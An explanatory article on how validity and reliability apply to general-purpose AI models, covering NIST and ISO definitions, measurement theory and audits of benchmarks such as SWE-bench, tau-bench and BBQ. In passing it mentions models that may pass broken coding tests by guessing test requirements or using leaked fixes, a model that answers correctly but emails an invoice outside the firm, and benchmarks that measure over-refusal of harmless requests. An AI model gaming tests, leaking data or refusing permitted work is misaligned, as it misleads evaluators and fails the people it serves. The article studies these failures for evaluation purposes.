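# Validity and reliability of general-purpose AI models

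## What "valid" and "reliable" mean for a model with many uses

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. The same model may draft letters, answer customers' questions, write software and read figures off scanned documents. A product built on it is valid for a use when objective evidence shows that the product meets the requirements of that use. It is reliable when it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Both ideas come from general engineering, and they are harder to apply when nobody can list all of a product's uses in advance.

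### The NIST and ISO definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States government's measurement agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023, as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. One part of the framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, takes four definitions from standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

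| Term | Definition | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Confirmation, by "objective evidence", that a system meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application" | ISO 9000:2015 |
| Reliability | Ability "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and in given conditions | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
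| Robustness | Ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |

NIST also says that evaluators should report accuracy together with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. For NIST, robustness covers unanticipated uses as well, where a system should limit harm to people in addition to maintaining performance. Accuracy and robustness can conflict. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

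The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base under the others and calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system that protects personal data and documents every step is still useless if its answers are wrong. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook, a companion volume of suggested actions, afterward, so the wording in the table may change.

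### Fit for the use, or true to the specification

Validation is easy to confuse with verification, which means checking that an output, a system or a claim meets a stated specification. Engineers often combine the two terms. NIST uses the abbreviation TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and Chance (2023), writing about autonomous systems, gives verification and validation a single definition. But Chance also points out that writing the specification is a separate task that has to come first, and that it is hard for autonomous systems.

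Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes for the nurse who takes over at night. The specification might require each summary to have at most 200 words, link every sentence to a line in the record, and mention only medicines that appear in the record. Software can check all of this. But a summary could pass every check and still leave out a patient's penicillin allergy. The tool would then pass verification without being valid for patient handovers. The hospital should add allergies to the specification, but the list of things a nurse might need has no obvious end. The hospital learns what the specification left out by trying the tool with nurses at realistic handovers.

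Similarly, a model can be consistent without being accurate, or accurate on average without being consistent. Consistency means giving the same result when the same task is run again under the same conditions. Suppose a firm uses a model to read the amount due from an invoice for 1,200 euros, of which 200 is tax. One model returns 1,000 on each of five runs because it picks up the subtotal, so it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Another returns 1,100, 1,300, 1,150, 1,250 and 1,200. These answers average to the correct amount, but four of the five would lead to a wrong payment.

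An average over many tasks can hide the same difference. A model that scores 80% on a hundred invoices may fail on the same twenty every time, or it may fail on any invoice about one time in five. If it fails on the same twenty, the firm can look for what they have in common, perhaps an odd layout, and send such invoices to a clerk. Random errors have no such pattern, but running the model three times and comparing the answers will expose many of them. This check doesn't catch consistent errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

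(In measurement theory "reliable" often means only "repeatable". Under the ISO wording the model that always returns 1,000 is unreliable, since it never performs as required.)

### Why a general-purpose model strains the definitions

Validation, in the ISO sense, concerns "a specific intended use", but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its supplier can test it on many tasks, and good results across them are some reason to expect it to do well on the next. Still, the supplier has not seen the notes a particular hospital will give the model, or the invoices a particular firm will. Validation requires evidence about the model in a specific use, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, is usually best placed to collect it. A high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) does not by itself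 validate the model for either job. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on testing, warns that tests confined to datasets can only predict effects from an approximation of expected use.

Reliability holds under "given conditions", but users can type anything into a text box. Under Measure 2.5, the item on validity and reliability, NIST advises defining a system's operating conditions and limits, monitoring what happens outside them, and logging the inputs whenever someone tries to use the system beyond its valid range. Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which a reliability claim holds. The developer of a system that reads one kind of X-ray can write these down and reject everything else. For a chat assistant, recognising that a request lies outside the valid range may be as hard as answering it.

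A language model's output also depends partly on chance. The model generates text piece by piece, and the software around it commonly picks each piece at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. This makes a single test run weak evidence and failures hard to investigate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents raised the second problem, noting that investigators struggle to reproduce what went wrong when systems give different outputs under similar conditions.

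Finally, the supplier can change the model. Unlike a pump that passed inspection in March, a model that a deployer reaches over the internet may have new weights or safety filters by June, possibly under the same name. The "item" in the ISO definition of reliability would then have changed partway through the time interval.

A statement such as "this model is reliable" is incomplete until someone specifies the use, the conditions and the version. The model is also only part of what can fail. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, even though no component appears to have failed on its own.

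### What a reliability claim needs

In a September 2026 paper, the reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie propose adapting their field's methods to AI. They hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (which they call the envelope), and documented evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues also count right answers reached in unacceptable ways, such as by breaking a policy, acting without authorisation, leaking private data or using a tool unsafely. In the invoice example, a model that reads the amount correctly but also emails the invoice to an outside address has failed. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, they also count a correct answer after an invalid chain of reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply because, as they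 acknowledge, a fluent chain of reasoning may be made up after the fact, so checking the written steps does not establish that the process that produced the answer was valid.

They also count it as a success when a system recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. That seems right for a single case, but a system that declined every case would then have a perfect record, so a deployer who uses this definition must also measure how much work the system completes. Two published failure rates are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of failure.

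Pan and colleagues' list of operating conditions includes the intended users, the range of inputs, the assumptions about tools, the changes of context that the deployer expects, and hostile use. For the invoice reader, the conditions could be scanned invoices in three languages from known suppliers, with one named version of the text-recognition software. A claim limited to these conditions is narrower than a claim about the model as a whole, and it is testable.

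The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and analysis of incidents afterwards, and it stays valid only while the conditions remain materially unchanged. Pan and colleagues want the deployer to record any change to the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow and retest whatever it affects. They do not specify which changes count as material. Rerunning every test after every small edit to a prompt would take up most of a deployer's time. A deployer also cannot judge whether a change to the model matters if they don't know that the supplier has made it.

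Evidence from use also has to account for how much a system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with older records of 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test vehicles from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by the number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. One company, Waymo, seemed at first to be improving slightly, but the trend could not be distinguished from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra scatter in the monthly counts. For AI services, the equivalent of miles would be hours of work or the number of tool calls, but Pan and colleagues note that organisations rarely record these. Without such a measure, a list of incidents can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often they occur.

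### Consistency, robustness, calibration and discrimination

"Reliable" covers several properties, so researchers measure them separately. Consistency, as in the invoice example, means getting the same result across repeated runs. Pan and colleagues also ask whether the system takes a similar path each time, and how often every run in a set succeeds. That last measure is much stricter than the average success rate, because one failed run makes the whole set count as a failure.

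Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under changes that should make little or no difference, such as a reworded request, a date in another format, or a tool that times out. It covers both how far performance falls and whether it falls gradually or collapses. A model can be consistent without being robust if it always gives the same good answer to one wording of a request and the same bad answer to another.

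Predictability is how well the model or an observer can predict whether the model will succeed at a task. When the prediction is stated as a confidence level, predictability has two parts. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on tasks where the model succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

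A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and vice versa. If it assigns 80% confidence to every invoice and is right about 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which invoices a clerk should check. If it assigns 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A firm that sent the clerk every invoice below 90% would catch no errors, while a 97% cut-off would catch them all. Pan and colleagues conclude that a deployer needs both calibration and discrimination when a confidence threshold determines whether a system acts, declines or asks for help.

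### Five practical matters

Organisations still have to work out how to apply these definitions in their daily work. *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, complements NIST's framework with a tool that teams can use to assess their own practice. It connects NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the stages of a system's life, from planning and data collection, through building and verification, to deployment and daily use. Knowledgespeak reported that Newman drew on papers, policy documents, interviews and a July 2022 workshop.

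A later Berkeley document, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), adapts NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC 23894 standard for developers of general-purpose models. Its guidance on Measure 2.5, selected from NIST's longer lists, includes documenting construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure), establishing measures of robustness and reliability, and checking the sources and citations in a model's outputs before release and in use.

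A general-purpose model raises five practical issues across those stages. Developers have to judge the quality of the training data, which requires some record of its provenance (where it came from and what was done to it). That record also helps them look for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can make a score overstate the model's ability. Developers and deployers both want to make the model's successes and failures predictable, so that they know which tasks not to give it. Someone also has to verify the model's outputs and its supplier's claims about it.

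Deployers also have to review their third-party dependencies, which are the models, datasets, tools and services that their system needs but other organisations control. NIST recommends monitoring these as external inputs, in the same way as training data. Operators, the people who use or supervise the system at work, may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a clerk who checks invoices but never disagrees with the model doesn't protect the firm from the model's errors. Training can aim to reduce this bias.

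Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Measurement theory covers what conclusions a test score can support, and benchmark audits check the tests themselves for faults. Researchers measure consistency by running one task many times, and prediction studies measure how well anyone can tell in advance where a model will fail. Evidence on verification comes from proofs, tests and outside evaluators. Records of deployed services show what happens when a product depends on someone else's model. To study training data, researchers vary the data and compare the resulting models, or audit the datasets directly. Trials with people and case reports show what operators do when the output they see is wrong.

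## What a test score can support, according to measurement theory

Measurement theory is the study of what conclusions a score can support. Psychologists and exam designers developed most of it because they had to infer things they could not observe, such as reading ability, from answers to a limited set of questions. Anyone who interprets a language model's benchmark score has to make the same kind of inference.

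### From a score to a decision

Suppose the firm with the invoices learns that a model scored 84% on a benchmark of 200 questions about financial documents, and therefore lets the model read invoices without a clerk. The firm has made four inferences: that the score reflects how well the model answered the benchmark questions, that the model would do about as well on similar questions, that doing well on such questions shows an ability to read financial documents, and that a model with this ability will succeed with the firm's own invoices.

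If the answers come from a single run, another run on the same questions might give 82% or 86%. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the scoring program may reject "1.200,00" because the key has "1,200.00". Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as an observation that depends on the model, the version of the benchmark, the prompts, the computing budget, the scoring procedure, the date and random error.

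It would be easy to generalize a score on 200 questions to similar ones if somebody had drawn the 200 at random from a list of all such questions, but usually no such list exists. For BIG-Bench Hard, a popular set of reasoning tasks, researchers picked 23 tasks out of 204 because no language model had at that time beaten the average human rater on them, so it is hard to say what wider population the tasks represent. Contamination can also invalidate the generalization. For this reason, NIST announced a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its questions away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

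An ability is a construct, which means it can't be measured directly. A model can answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, for example by ruling out badly written options. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2025), cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. Changing the names leaves the arithmetic the same, so part of the score must reflect something other than arithmetic ability.

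Even a real ability may not carry over to the job, because the firm's invoices may be creased photographs with handwritten corrections. A percentage score also weights every question equally, but misreading one payment of 90,000 euros costs the firm more than misreading fifty taxi receipts.

### Five kinds of validity

Psychologists have names for the kinds of evidence that support these inferences.

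| Kind | Definition | Language-model example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct validity | The test measures the ability that its authors claim | Scores on an arithmetic test stay the same when only the names in the problems change |
| Content validity | The questions cover the whole ability or job, in sensible proportions | A test for the invoice reader has credit notes, foreign currencies and bad scans about as often as the firm receives them |
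| Criterion validity | Scores agree with, or predict, a separate outcome that matters | Models with higher scores make fewer errors when clerks check their work on real invoices |
| Convergent validity | Tests of the same ability agree with each other | Models that do well on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, also do well on FrontierMath, a harder set |
| Discriminant validity | Tests of different abilities agree less than tests of the same ability | MATH scores follow FrontierMath scores more closely than they follow scores on history trivia |

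Construct validity is the broadest of the five kinds, and the others supply evidence for it. Convergent evidence is weak on its own. Kearns points out that if MATH scores correlated as strongly with history trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, the data would be no better evidence of mathematical ability than of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Criterion validity is the kind of validity most directly relevant to a decision, and it requires data from outside the test. Evidence about a test's internal structure cannot replace that data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed economic benchmarks for leading models with structural tests, which examine how many abilities underlie a set of scores, and with predictive tests. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Auditors have since looked for validity evidence in published benchmarks, and one audit reviewed 445 papers.

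### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on inferences from a model's answers to its performance on a benchmark, and from the benchmark to similar questions. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often conflate the two.

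The same percentage can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, one complete run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because a different set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

Suppose model A answers 160 of 200 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 168 (84%). The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to the next. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.8 points for A and 2.6 for B. If an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference runs from about −3.5 to +11.5,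 so the analyst cannot tell which model would do better on the wider population of questions.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. If they differ on only 12 of them, with B alone right on 10 and A alone right on 2, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.7 points, and the interval runs from just under 1 point to just over 7 in B's favour. Pairing helps less when the models fail on different questions. If they differed on 40, with B alone right on 24 and A alone right on 16, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the interval would again include zero.

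This calculation requires the result for each question, so readers can't do it from a leaderboard that gives only two percentages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish those results.

Repeated trials reduce only part of the error. A single right-or-wrong answer from model A has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose that 0.10 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.06 from inconsistency on the same question (invented figures, for illustration). The standard errors, in percentage points, would then be:

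| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 |

The last 2.2 points of error come from having only 200 questions, and rerunning those questions cannot remove them. The usual formula, which gave 2.8, is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the error in benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, makes the same criticism of the simple average. With one run per question, an analyst cannot separate the variance between questions from the variance between runs, and so cannot calculate the smaller error for benchmark accuracy.

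### The mixed model and what it showed

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. "Mixed" means that some terms are fixed values and others are random draws from a distribution. A simple version for benchmark data is

$$\log\frac{p_{mq}}{1-p_{mq}} = \theta_m + u_q, \qquad u_q \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

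Here $p_{mq}$ is the probability that AI model *m* answers question *q* correctly, $\theta_m$ is a fixed value for that model, and $u_q$ is how easy the question is. The equation treats the $u_q$ as draws from a normal distribution, which represents the wider population of questions. A model with $\theta_m = 1.4$ has an 80% chance of answering an average question ($u_q = 0$) correctly and a 35% chance on a hard one with $u_q = -2$. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance over all questions in that population, about 76% if σ is 1.

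In this version, the gain in precision depends on assuming that the ease of questions follows a normal distribution, and that a question hard for one AI model is equally hard for the others after adjusting for their overall levels. An evaluator can partly check these assumptions against the data and add terms to the statistical model where they fail.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The confidence intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for a method that averages repeated runs, and narrowest for the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). The analysis implies that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when their generalized accuracy is indistinguishable.

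The estimates of question difficulty showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people. In either case, a test built from questions that people judged "easy" or "hard" may not have the intended mix of difficulty.

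A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) showed that performance varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between runs of the same question on the logic task. A deployer would therefore look for the table questions the models often get wrong, but rerun the logic questions.

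Scores can vary far more between questions than between AI systems. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a linear mixed model to estimate both variances and found 0.040 between questions within a benchmark, ten times the 0.004 between systems. The choice of questions therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of systems to compare.

### From questions to abilities

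Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers use, gives every question its own curve. The three-parameter version is

$$p_{mq} = c_q + \frac{1-c_q}{1+e^{-a_q(\theta_m-b_q)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_q$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination $a_q$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones, and $c_q$ is the chance of guessing right, for example 0.2 with five options. If every $a_q$ is 1 and every $c_q$ is 0, the formula reduces to the mixed model above, where difficulty is the negative of ease.

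Ability estimates let evaluators compare systems that took different questions, as *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argued early on. This works if enough systems or questions overlap to put the results on a common scale. But an ability estimate is not a success rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two models with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates. If one model fails ten vague questions that don't separate strong models from weak ones, and the other fails ten that separate them sharply, the first gets the higher estimate.

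Kearns works with whole tests instead of single questions, and estimates several abilities at once. His starting point is the latent factor model from psychology:

$$x = Lf + e$$

For each AI model, *x* is the list of its scores, *f* is a shorter list of its abilities, and *e* is error specific to each test. The matrix *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. For convergent validity, two mathematics tests should both have positive loadings on the same ability, and for discriminant validity, a history test should have a smaller loading on that ability than either mathematics test.

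Larger AI models do better at nearly everything, so a factor that looks like general ability may only reflect the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and was moderately related to size, and a second factor with 16%. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the abilities directly and replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves adapted from IRT. It produced two large factors instead of one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A third, with 14%, depended on much the same tasks as the ordinary factor model's second factor. Kearns interprets the three as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of changes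 over several steps.

He concludes that including size shows that the general factor is an illusion. His own comparison makes this doubtful, because a version with the S-shaped curves but without the size term produced similar factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curves seem to explain most of the result, although adding size did improve the fit on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

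Kearns also tested whether the abilities predict new scores. He left out one task at a time, fitted the prediction on the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The structured model had a lower error than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a lower average error (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, on sequences of events in time, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. The thesis therefore offers a workable way to state and test construct validity, but the evidence that these particular abilities are the right ones is still weak.

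The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

### Do item-response models suit AI systems?

Exam boards apply IRT to many students and comparatively few questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, object that AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the standard tools are designed for, and that the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, using question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and compared four estimation tools. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable rankings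 and question parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a standard software package returned no estimates for synthetic benchmarks of 2,000 and 5,000 questions. Adding questions made the estimates of ability more precise but did little to improve those of the question parameters, while adding AI models had the opposite effect. Results from twenty models on a benchmark of thousands of questions are therefore a poor basis for discarding individual questions as "undiscriminating".

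One reply is that simple averages also have problems. A model whose developer reports only hard tests will have a low average, and IRT can correct for that. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) makes this case by simulation, but it generates the answers from an item-response model, which gives IRT an advantage it may not have on real data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explores using probabilities in place of right-or-wrong answers, which would provide more information about each system. Its simulations draw abilities from a normal distribution, so they do not address the part of the objection about how abilities are distributed.

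*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) provides a better test because it uses real scores. It collected developers' reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with only about 10% of the possible scores present. It then fitted an IRT-style curve to each benchmark and predicted how models would rank on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter comparison, using all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839, so a single ability scale did carry information to new tests. However, a linear method without such curves reached 0.849, which suggests that the gain came from using more benchmarks and that the curves added no visible benefit.

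An analyst can also avoid assuming how abilities are distributed by giving each AI model its own fixed value, as in the mixed model above. The normal distribution then describes the questions, which are plentiful. This doesn't solve the problem of estimating the parameters of individual questions, because each estimate still depends on only as many test-takers as there are models. These parameters may also change when a benchmark is translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of benchmarks and found that difficulty was the most stable parameter and that discrimination was less stable than guessing.

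Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to know what sample sizes and checks IRT needs; they do not reject the method. On the present evidence, an ability scale is reasonable for comparing many AI models with incomplete scores, provided that someone tests its predictions on held-out data. Claims about single questions, or about the order of a few closely matched models, need more support.

### Evidence from the place of use

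Better statistics cannot replace data from the job itself. Even the interface can matter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* found that scores obtained through an API, the connection that software uses to reach a model, do not reliably predict scores from the chatbot interfaces that ordinary users see. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST, Princeton researchers refer to a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. Kearns concedes that the tasks he analysed are contrived and bear little resemblance to real situations.

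The firm therefore has to test the model on its own invoices, and statistics can help it decide how many to check. If it draws 300 at random and the model reads all of them correctly, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate on such invoices is below about 1%. Like any reliability claim, this holds only for the conditions and model version the firm tested.

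## What audits of benchmarks have found

A benchmark score can be misleading even when the statistics are right. The questions may test something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the answers may have been in the model's training data. Auditors have found all of these faults, some of them in benchmarks that AI companies cited when announcing new models.

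### What 445 papers report about their own tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 articles that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

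| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| Defines the ability that the benchmark tests | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark measures this ability | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Picks at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing scores | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

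Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were for concepts that experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness".

Because few benchmarks select their questions at random, a model's score is weaker evidence of how it would do on similar questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

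These counts describe what the papers report, so they are only indirect evidence of the benchmarks' quality. A paper may bring no argument for a sound benchmark, or argue carefully for one with errors in its answer key. The reviewers also had to use a good deal of judgment. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

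Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity from anyone who treats the scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. A model can fail a GSM8K problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

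Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, ranked the models on each, and calculated how well the rankings agreed for every pair of benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks from this analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

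Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should if the labels are informative. Among the safety benchmarks, even tests with the same label frequently had correlations close to zero or negative, as was found for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content.

Desai and colleagues used answers to individual questions to test whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item-response model with a single ability for both and another with a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.011 on average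 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

The results did support some of the labels. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it also declines harmless ones. For these pairs, modeling separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.062, the largest gain for any combination of labels.

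The clearest problem with a single test is that BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, may partly measure reasoning ability rather than bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

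The scoring format also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple choice, free answers that software matches against a key, and free answers that another language model grades. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might rank models alike even if the two abilities are distinct, because stronger models do better at nearly everything and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general effect. Bias benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several unrelated things. The case against using BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias is stronger than the case against whole categories of benchmarks, because one can see from BBQ's questions how a model could fail them without being biased.

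### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified takes tasks from the history of open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. The benchmark became a standard measure of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

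OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve. According to the website Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or problem description. Many of the tests rejected working code. A test can do this by requiring a function name that the bug report never mentions.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, which is where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. Those 138 are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 59.4% of them is 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. An audit of the other 362 problems could find more.

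OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had longer and more realistic tasks. Less than five months later, it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI had used an automated pipeline to examine the models' attempts, the task data and the records of failures, and concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to drawing the tasks from real software projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading.

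The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that passed only the working ones would score at most about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or had access to the original fix. The 30% estimate may also be too high. It deserves an independent check because it comes from OpenAI, whose products the benchmark ranks against those of competitors.

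### How a wrong key makes a model look overconfident

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of confidence more than measures of accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents (models that use tools over several steps) handle customer service requests.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 45 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If errors in the answer key cause ten of those correct answers to be marked wrong, the agent scores 35 out of 50, or 70%, and appears overconfident by 20 points. Such errors can also lower measured discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If another agent gave 95% confidence to its correct answers and 60% to its real errors, the same key would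 put ten of its 95% answers among the failures.

Such errors in the answer key may not invalidate a comparison of agents' accuracy, because every agent that solves those ten tasks loses credit. They can still distort a measure of calibration, which compares an agent's confidence with its own recorded success rate. A developer who responded to the apparent overconfidence by making a well-calibrated agent less confident would make it underconfident.

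The Princeton researchers retested agents on a subset of τ-bench without the known grading errors. Almost every agent's predictability score improved. Benchmark errors may therefore explain some of the agents' overconfidence in published results, although the improvement doesn't establish that the agents were well calibrated.

### Finding bad questions from the answers

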